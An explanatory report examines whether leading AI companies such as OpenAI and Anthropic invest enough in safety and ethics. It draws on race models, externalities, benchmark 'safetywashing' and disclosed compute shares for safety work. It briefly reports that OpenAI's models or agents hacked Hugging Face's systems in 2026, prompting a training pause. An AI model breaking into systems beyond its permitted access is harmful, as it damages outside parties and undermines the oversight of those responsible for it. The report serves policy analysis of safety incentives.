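# Do leading AI companies invest in safety and ethics? The evidence, and the incentives behind it

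## Safety, ethics and the interests of an AI company

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. They also describe their work as a service to humanity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits everyone. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models, says it wants to bring the world safely through the arrival of transformative AI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says it builds AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, also train models that are close to the most capable.

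Reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). But the paper leaves the companies' values out of its analysis of what research to expect, partly because companies may come to care more about profit as more money is at stake.

It is easy to show that leading AI companies invest something in safety and ethics. It is harder to tell whether they invest enough, and whether they do it out of conviction, because the law requires it, because they fear a scandal, or because customers prefer products that behave well. The motive matters for predicting what a company will do, since one that does safety work only where customers reward it will stop where they no longer do.

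### Four terms

*Safety work* is research, testing, safeguards and monitoring meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or its own behaviour. For example, testers try to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, and engineers then build a filter against such answers. *Ethics work*, which many companies call responsible AI, deals with fairness, privacy, effects on users and society, and the choice of which uses and customers to accept. A company might, for instance, check whether a model that sorts job applications ranks the same CV lower under a woman's name.

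*Capabilities work* aims to make models do more, or do it better or more cheaply, as when a company teaches a coding assistant to repair a whole program instead of a single line. *Compute* is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run models. Suggesting a dinner takes a chatbot very little compute, while training the chatbot can occupy thousands of chips for months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's supply at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That supply is large, but a chip running a safety test cannot serve a customer at the same time.

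Writers draw the line between safety and ethics in different places. Delaney, Guest and Williams count only research against large-scale misuse or accidents as safety. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, include systemic bias and violations of privacy among the harms that AI safety should prevent. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for lawmakers, concentrates on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to significant death, injury or damage. A company that tests thoroughly for biological weapons but has nobody working on discrimination can therefore do well under a narrow definition and poorly under a broad one.

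### Where the lines blur

Safety is harder to separate from capabilities, because some work improves both. The standard example is a method that OpenAI used to make its models follow instructions. GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, had learned to predict the next word on web pages rather than to do what a user asks. It often invented facts, produced abusive text or ignored the request.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried to correct this in three steps. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to push GPT-3 towards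 answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have contained only information from the request, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The improvement in toxicity was smaller, with about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the request asked for respectful language. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias, the measure that belongs most clearly to ethics work.

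OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) credits the InstructGPT models to the company's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The same announcement made the models the default for customers who build products on OpenAI's systems. Jan Leike, then a researcher at the company, told VentureBeat that customers with early access already preferred InstructGPT and that it had handled about half of the traffic before it became the default. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, said the safer, more aligned models were doing much better in the market. Following instructions more faithfully also created a safety risk, because such a model will follow harmful instructions too, and Leike conceded that users could ask InstructGPT for bad or harmful advice.

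InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because a company with no interest in safety would also have had good reason to build it. Delaney and colleagues argue that no clear boundary separates safety from capabilities research. Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work by how much it also advances capabilities. Monitoring for harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms add little to what a model can do, while improvements in reliability and much technical alignment research also make it more capable. A company with no interest in safety would be less likely to fund the first group, although customers may pay for monitoring too.

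Anthropic extends the overlap to its whole business. In the research agenda of its in-house institute, Anthropic (2026) repeats its view that effective safety research requires close contact with the most advanced systems. If this is right, some of the money Anthropic spends on training ever larger models is a cost of safety research. The view also suits a company whose revenue depends on those models, and a budget breakdown cannot show whether it is true.

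### Who bears the harm and who shares the benefit

Economists use the idea of an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a firm's decision that falls on people outside the firm, to explain why a profitable company might spend too little on safety. If criminals use a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the company that made the chatbot may lose customers and face lawsuits, but the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. In 2026 OpenAI's own models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, so part of the cost of OpenAI's failure fell on a firm that had no say in it.

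Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. It prevents $20 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the company would bear only a quarter of the damage. The safeguard would then save the company an expected $5 million, and a company that counts only its own money will not buy it. More generally, let *H* be the total harm from an accident, *d* the amount by which a safeguard lowers its probability, and *k* the share of the harm that the company bears. The safeguard is worth having if it costs less than *d* × *H*, but it pays the company only if it costs less than *k* × *d* × *H*. For a very large accident, *k* may be small, since a company cannot lose more than it owns.

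The calculation also defines "enough" as the amount a company would spend if it had to bear the whole harm itself. Nobody can work out that amount with confidence, because both *d* and *H* are guesses for accidents that have never happened, and two careful people may differ by a factor of a hundred.

The benefits of safety research raise a related problem. A *public good*, such as clean air, is something that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily stop them from using. A published method for detecting when a model deceives its users comes close, because every rival can adopt it without leaving less for the company that paid for the research. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may therefore supply too little safety, since a company pays the cost alone but shares the benefit, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others to pay. Competition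 can make this problem worse, as it does in models of technology races.

Companies keep part of the benefit of their safety research, which weakens the argument. Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial reasons to do this research. A good reputation attracts customers and skilled staff, regulation may require the work, and some of it makes products more useful, as human feedback did for InstructGPT. Companies can also keep their findings private. An unpublished safeguard protects only the firm's own product, which restores the incentive to pay for it but leaves everyone else less safe than they might be. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies may do less safety research if the public expects them to give it away.

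Theory therefore predicts that companies will invest substantially in some kinds of safety work, such as filters that prevent embarrassing headlines, and underinvest in others, such as research that addresses dangers no customer has yet encountered and produces results rivals can copy.

### Inputs, outputs and conduct

Three kinds of evidence help show whether companies behave this way: the resources a firm puts into safety, the results of that work, and what the firm does when safety requires it to give something up.

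The money, compute and people that a company devotes to safety are the most direct measure of its investment, and tracking them over time can show whether safety keeps pace as the company grows. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes the allocation of compute as one of three figures that AI companies could make public. Any such figure depends on how work is divided between safety and capabilities. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic classed compute that served both equally as capability, and called its safety figure conservative for that reason. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule, under which any compute with a positive effect on capabilities counts as capabilities compute, though they admit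 that a crisp definition is hard to give. Their rule would count the training of InstructGPT as capabilities work, while a company that sorted by intention could count all of it as safety.

The sorting also leaves things out. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of the safety work in Anthropic's count, but no ethics work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself calls compute an imperfect gauge, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. A large budget may also fund poor research.

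Outputs are papers, test results and working safeguards. Outsiders can check these more directly than a budget figure, by reading a paper or trying to break a safeguard. But a count of papers leaves out unpublished research. Delaney and colleagues write that research may go unpublished because rivals could use it, attackers could learn from it, or nobody found the time to write it up.

Test results have a different weakness, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured in *Safetywashing*. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, from mathematics to medical questions, and used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the single scale along which the models differed most. That scale captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's place on it as its capability score. They then compared how the models ranked on capability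 with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were the same, zero means they were unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

| Safety test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
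| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Prejudiced guesses when facts are missing | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Tests of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates with capability more strongly than that measures little else. A company can train a larger model, score higher on such a test, and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". They criticise Google DeepMind for citing as a safety measure a version of BBQ in which the question supplies the facts needed to answer it. That version correlates with capability at 76.8%. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed.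 A low correlation does not make a test good, but the tests in the bottom rows are still informative. Greater capability alone did not improve results on them, so a company that does well on them has probably worked to do so.

Outside assessors can correct some of this, within limits the company sets. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to sensitive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others a roadmap for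 going faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Here too the company had both a commercial and a safety reason for what it did, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which weighed more.

The best evidence of a company's motives is what it does when safety conflicts with its commercial interests, such as whether it delays a product, turns down a contract or stops a training run. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The pause showed that OpenAI was willing to give up valuable time in a competitive race, which no number of published papers would have shown.

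Even so, one decision can have several causes. A company that pauses work after a public accident may also want to calm regulators and customers, and outsiders seldom know how much it gave up or what it would have done if nobody had noticed the accident. Such cases are also few, and they are unevenly reported because a company has more reason to announce the sacrifices it makes than to mention those it considered and rejected.

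## How competition changes what firms spend on safety

How much a company loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do. It keeps its position if they pause too, but they may take the customers, investors and staff it hoped to win if they carry on. A company setting a safety budget therefore has to guess what the others will do, and economists use simple hypothetical games to work out how companies would act on such guesses.

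### Two firms in a race

Suppose two firms are building the same AI system, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. Each firm can be careful and test thoroughly before release, or be fast and skip most of the tests. Firms that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a fast firm beats a careful one with probability 0.8. Each fast firm also adds a 10% chance of an accident that costs both firms 50, for instance because customers lose faith in the technology. Going fast therefore costs a firm and its rival an expected 5 each in accidents.

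If both firms are careful, each expects 50, half of the prize. If only one goes fast, it expects 75 (80 from the race less 5 for accidents), while the careful firm expects 15 (20 less 5). If both go fast, each expects 40 (50 less 10 for accidents). The table shows what a firm can expect from each choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 15 |
| Firm is fast | 75 | 40 |

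Each firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 75 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 15 if the rival is fast. Both firms therefore go fast and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been careful. Both can foresee this, but neither has a reason to act differently. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table covers only the two firms, so any harm to outsiders (the externality) is in addition to the 10 that each firm loses.

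In either column, moving fast is worth 25 to a firm, because it raises the firm's expected winnings by 30 and its expected losses by 5. A penalty on the firm that causes the accident would make being careful the better choice if it were above 250, since a fast firm has only a 10% chance of having to pay it. A premium from customers would also make being careful the better choice if it were above 25 and a careful firm received it whether or not it finished first.

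The penalty may be hard to enforce because it is two and a half times the prize, and a firm that owns only 100 cannot pay it. For that firm the expected penalty is at most 10, so it still expects to gain at least 15 more by choosing speed.

The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.8. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 55% of the time, speed would add 5 to both its expected winnings and its expected losses, so the firm would gain nothing. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies are in such a race is over how much a few months' lead is worth.

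### Why the pressure may be strong in AI

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI. They define responsible development as testing a system as it is built, studying its likely effects on society before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This definition covers both safety and ethics work. Such work takes time and money. It can also result in a slower product, such as a self-driving car with a speed limit, or in lost business, as when a company refuses to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

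Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, yet they do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive in older industries. They expect all three pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Courts may struggle to blame one company for a diffuse harm such as falling trust in online sources, and the largest accidents could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can avoid them by moving to another country. Developers may not know how risky their own systems are either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety without meaning to. Few laws dealt specifically with AI when the paper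 appeared, so its account of regulation is probably the most out of date.

Competition then reduces spending further. The first company to market can lock in users who would find switching troublesome, and hire scarce researchers before others do. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs too. This "race to the bottom" can continue until winning is barely worth the risk, and it is worse when the leaders are close together.

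Askell and colleagues acknowledge the weakest assumption in their argument, that being first brings a large advantage. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this often outweighs the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, to examine something close to the worst case.

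### Five things that make cooperation likelier

In this literature, companies "cooperate" when they keep up an acceptable level of safety work, and they can do so while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues work out when a company would choose this. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival being careful. Let *a* be its payoff when both are careful, *b* when it is careful and the rival is fast, *c* when it is fast and the rival is careful, and *d* when both are fast. Being careful is rational if

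*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Changing any of the five quantities can make cooperation more likely. The everyday examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarizes the paper for general readers.

| Factor | Change in the two-firm example | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A firm thinks it likelier that its rival will be careful | Companies reveal what resources they put into safety |
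| Shared upside | Two careful firms get more than 50 each | Fraud and risk specialists from different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | A careful firm gets more than 15 against a fast one | The EU requires lead-free solder, so a manufacturer that keeps using lead does the others little harm |
| Low advantage | A fast firm gets less than 75 against a careful one | A non-standard USB connector fits few devices, so its maker gains little |
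| Shared downside | Two fast firms get less than 40 each | After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry paid for its own inspectorate |

With the original payoffs, the left side of the inequality is 25 below the right for every value of *p*, so a firm would go fast even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. Now suppose that customers adopt AI more widely when both firms are careful, and that this brings each firm an extra 50. Mutual care is then worth 100 to each. Going fast earns a firm 25 less than being careful if its rival is careful, but 25 more if its rival goes fast, so a firm will be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Published safety budgets and outside inspections could give firms that confidence, but they would not be enough with the original payoffs, which would have to change.

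The nuclear example supports that conclusion. Askell and colleagues compare the nuclear inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry that observers generally consider less successful. This may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish companies.

A one-off game is probably too pessimistic a model, because real companies compete repeatedly and can punish a rival that cuts corners. It is also too simple, because companies can be careful to different degrees and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement.

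### What happens with more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, rather than choosing to be either careful or fast. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call "doom". They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that doom would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

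Their main result is that splitting the industry among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Intuitively, a firm with no rivals will win the prize anyway and can wait, whereas one of ten equal firms still has nine-tenths of the prize to gain by hurrying. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that the result challenges the assumption that more competition necessarily produces better outcomes.

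A credible promise to go slowly can help in this model, but not in the two-firm example, where speed is worth the same 25 whether the rival is careful or fast. Here, firms can divide their budgets between speed and safety and adjust the split when a rival changes course. If one firm commits to more safety and less speed, the others need less speed to keep up. They can then move resources into safety, which they value because doom would ruin them too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that all the firms can end up better off. The promise has to be hard to break, because a company that persuaded its rivals to slow down would be tempted to overtake them.

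A less expected finding is that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only below a critical number of firms. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but they still race because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe and would lose its chance of the prize. A similar thing happens in the two-firm example if an accident costs each firm 280 instead of 50. Two fast firms then expect to lose 6 each, but a firm that switched to being careful would expect to lose 8, and one that left the race would expect to lose 28. This may explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn of disaster and keep building AI.

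When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the danger falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number and rises if there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms, because firms with more to spend would put some of it into safety. The economists find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project that enters the race.

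Competition also gives AI companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because under a rule that binds everyone, no company has to sacrifice safety to keep pace. Calls for regulation are therefore weak evidence of a company's motives.

The model leaves out several things that matter for judging real companies. It treats speed and safety as competing uses of the same resources, but some work, such as training InstructGPT, serves both. It also assumes that a catastrophe hits every firm alike, so it has little bearing on ethics work or on a faulty product that mainly hurts its maker. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the model as a static game, which means that firms cannot watch a rival slow down and respond.

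### Watching a rival stop

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same pace until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end all profits, and the risk disappears only when both have stopped. Each firm compares the percentage that a little more development would add to its profits with the chance that it would cause the disaster. If another month would add 3% and carries a 1% risk, the firm continues even if its rival has stopped. Once the risk exceeds the gain, the firm prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too.

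If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger grows without limit, though perhaps later than a single firm would. If they find out only after a long delay, neither wants to stop first, and they may race until the disaster happens. The same can happen, however good the monitoring, if each firm thinks the other will probably never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it can also lead a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

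Two company heads have said they are in this position. Fudenberg and Koh quote a discussion in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may make it even harder. A company that never intended to pause could make the same statements.

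### When profit favours safety

These models mainly describe what a firm loses by being careful, but it can also gain, often enough to make safety profitable. Customers are the most obvious source of these gains. OpenAI's 2019 summary points out that few people would pay much for a car without working brakes. Similarly, a business that puts a chatbot in front of its customers will want one that does not insult them. But customers reward what they can notice. They soon find out whether a chatbot is rude, but they may never be affected by a weakness that could help someone make a biological weapon.

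A company that causes a public accident may damage its reputation, lose customers and attract regulators. But if the public blames AI in general, competitors bear part of the damage, and the company will not count that part when it decides how much to spend on safety.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to people who never used its product, which customers and reputation don't reliably do. Insurance can strengthen this effect by replacing a distant, uncertain loss with a yearly premium. In the two-firm example, an insurer would have to charge a fast firm at least 25 to cover a penalty of 250, while a careful firm, which adds no risk of an accident, could get the same cover for almost nothing. This only works if the insurer can tell the two apart. If it can't, it will charge both the same, and being careful won't lower a firm's premium.

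Hiring may be the strongest of these incentives for the leading companies, because skilled researchers are scarce and many care how their employer behaves. Askell and colleagues note that technology workers had already shown strong concern about the social effects of their work. A company that attracts better researchers by being careful also loses less speed. In the two-firm example, this would lower the fast firm's chance of winning from 0.8 towards 0.55, the point at which choosing speed is no longer worthwhile.

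### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the front

Hermle (2024), in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, argues that although some companies may want to spend more on safety than profit justifies, they cannot do so for long in a competitive market. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and very rich investors can fund it, and they expect a return. If they suspected that a developer might shelve a model costing billions to prevent harm it would never have to pay for, they would do better to back a less cautious rival. The cautious developer must then pursue profit as hard as its rivals or fall behind. If this is right, unusual company structures and voluntary safety policies will last only until they become expensive.

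Hermle still expects companies to keep funding technical safety research, which he accepts often makes products better. He doubts the promises and structures that are supposed to restrain companies.

Investors have been more tolerant of limits on profit than the argument implies. They put billions into OpenAI when its structure capped their profits, and into Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A sceptic can reply that investors expected the limits to be loosened once enough money was at stake. A company with a comfortable lead or loyal customers may also be able to act on its leaders' convictions for years, since competition rarely eliminates every firm that makes less profit than it could. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

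The claim that companies spend on safety only out of self-interest is almost impossible to test, because someone can always explain the spending as an investment in reputation. Events could disprove the narrower claim that companies will keep profitable safety work but weaken their other commitments as rivals catch up or the cost rises.

Taken together, the models and arguments suggest that a leading AI company is more likely to invest in safety and ethics when:

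- customers can tell a safer product from a riskier one, and prefer it;
- the same work makes the product more useful;
- the company pays for most of the harm it causes, through lawsuits, fines, insurance or lost sales, and has enough money to do so;
- a delay costs little, because rivals are far behind or being first brings no lasting advantage;
- the company can check that its rivals are being careful too, and they would find it hard to go back on their promises;
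- valuable staff would leave, or refuse to join, if it neglected safety or accepted work they object to;
- investors will tolerate spending that does not pay, if the company wants to do more than profit requires.

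## Computing power for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). When a company rations computing power this way, the share that goes to safety is a fair guide to how much it will give up for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published percentages, but these measure different things, so readers can easily mistake a small commitment for a large one.

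### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". This meant a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Because OpenAI's total supply would grow very fast in that time, the effort would get less than a fifth of the total.

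If total compute triples every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock is 6.7% of the 2024 stock (20 ÷ 3) and 2.2% of the 2025 stock (20 ÷ 9). OpenAI's capacity grew at about that rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts it at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* also finds that OpenAI's spending on compute roughly triples each year.

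OpenAI did not say how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so the commitment could mean very different amounts of compute. The table shows what share of OpenAI's total compute the effort would receive under each reading if that total tripled every year.

| Reading of the promise | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, whatever the total | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, in use every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
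| A fifth of the 2023 stock, split into four yearly parts | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

If the 2023 stock is 100 units, the top row adds up to 260 units over the three years, the middle row to 60 and the bottom row to 15. The word "secured" adds uncertainty in the other direction, because it may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Power figures also understate growth, since newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, from the equivalent of 384,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million.

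In May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who leave a company in frustration may remember the requests it refused better than those it approved. But if they are right that OpenAI refused the team's requests, the shortfall did not happen because a new team had no use for so many chips.

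OpenAI responded in a letter to US senators that summer. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period", that it had always meant this for safety work across the company, and that it was still upholding the commitment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted the same claim.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer, and it tied the 20% to controlling superintelligent AI. The wider reading makes the promise much easier to keep, since tests and filters that OpenAI needs for its products anyway could count towards it. OpenAI gave no figures to support its claim, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept even this version of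 the promise.

If the economic arguments are right, companies will neglect safety work such as research on controlling machines that do not exist yet. The refusals that Kahn reported fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it, because chips were scarce throughout the industry and OpenAI may have refused other teams as well.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. The estimate covers alignment, interpretability and evaluations, and Anthropic calls it conservative.

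News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Infobae, Business Today and Aditya Soni's report on KSL.com give it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI agents carry out themselves, which is double safety's 6% share of Anthropic's R&D compute overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research accounted for 12% of R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. Ghaffary supports the first version, giving a range of 6 to 12% for safety "depending on the type of research being done". The reports agree on the 6%, so it is the safer figure to use.

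One week is a short sample, because safety's share will be low in the middle of a large training run and high when a company is testing a finished model before release. Anthropic also chose the week, defined the categories and did the counting. It plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor figures like these, but it published the 6% before they had started. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to change if companies agreed to slow down together.

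The 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it excludes the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI believes that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If R&D used 60% of Anthropic's compute in July 2026, safety research used 0.06 × 0.6 = 3.6% of the total. That share would be 3% if R&D used 50%, and 4.8% if it used 80%. These estimates probably exclude the filters that check customers' conversations for misuse, because those run alongside the product and aren't part of the research budget.

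Even a small share of Anthropic's computing budget is a lot of money. Josh You puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion, or almost $40 billion a year. If safety research costs as much per unit of compute as everything else, a 3.6% share would cost about $1.4 billion a year, more than three times the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023.

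The same growth makes any share hard to maintain. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year. If R&D compute grows at that rate, compute for safety must also quadruple to stay at 6%. If it only doubled each year, its share would fall to 3% after one year and 1.5% after two, yet the company could truthfully say it had doubled its investment in safety. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's July figure whether the share is rising or falling, and Anthropic would have to publish the figure regularly for them to find out.

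Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, so 6% of research compute may not be low. A team that studies how a model represents a lie, for example, may need only a few chips, even if the work takes several years. But Leike's complaint shows that a safety team can run short of compute, and a company that uses 94% of its research compute for other things could give safety much more.

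Anthropic's estimated 3.6% is somewhat above the 2.2% that OpenAI's promise would have come to in 2025 if OpenAI had kept it in full. The comparison is rough because the years differ, and because OpenAI says its promise covers all its safety work, while Anthropic's figure covers research. Still, these two percentages are much closer to each other than the "20%" and "6%" figures are.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

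OpenAI has made several statements about how it divides its compute, but none gives a total for safety. In February 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that "long-term, foundational research" accounted for the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. He was replying to claims by ten current and former employees cited in The Irish Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to OpenAI said that researchers working on other projects were often denied compute or given too little to test an idea properly.

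Chen's category is much wider than safety. He mentioned OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher, which is capabilities work, as part of the same programme. The dispute is still relevant to safety because safety teams draw on the same pool of chips. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests. If the employees' account is right, pressure from a close rival moved compute away from work without a short-term benefit, as models of technology races predict. The employees did not report that safety research in particular lost compute.

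In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use as overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. For every 100 units of compute doing a job, another 20 are used to monitor it. Monitoring therefore takes 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%, of the compute for the jobs it covers, and none of the compute for other jobs. This does not fulfil OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20%, which was for research into unsolved problems. But monitoring adds little to what a model can do, so using this much compute for it is a real sacrifice for the company.

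In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chen told MIT Technology Review about a shift of 5 to 10% of compute towards safety. That figure is an addition to what safety work already had, so OpenAI's new total can't be worked out without the starting point. A gain of 5 to 10 percentage points would bring safety to 6 to 11% of compute if it started at 1%, or 9 to 14% if it started at 4%. Comparing the total with Anthropic's 6% would also require knowing whether Chen meant a share of all compute or only of research compute. If the shift lasts, even the low end would be a large change compared with Anthropic's figure.

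There seems to be no comparable public figure for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For the first two, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI explains that both labs receive compute from a parent company that also runs advertising and other AI services, and that this ordinary business is not cleanly separated from frontier research. The lack of figures is not evidence that the three companies use less compute for safety than Anthropic, but it gives outsiders no basis for saying that they use more.

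### Proposals for counting compute

Several proposals from November 2026 would make such figures comparable. The most detailed comes from Dean and Larsen, who want AI companies to shift compute away from capabilities work and need a way to check whether they have. Each company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips, recording the person responsible, the type of chip and the time used. It would convert the time into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and sort the jobs into categories. The shares in the table are an invented example of a company under no limits.

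| Category | What it covers | Example share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answering requests through apps and other companies' products | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Conversations that the company later uses to improve its models | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Automatic checks for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | All research and development that makes models more able | 64% |
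| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effect on ability, including most safety research | 4% |
| Idle | Spare, broken or newly delivered chips | 7% |

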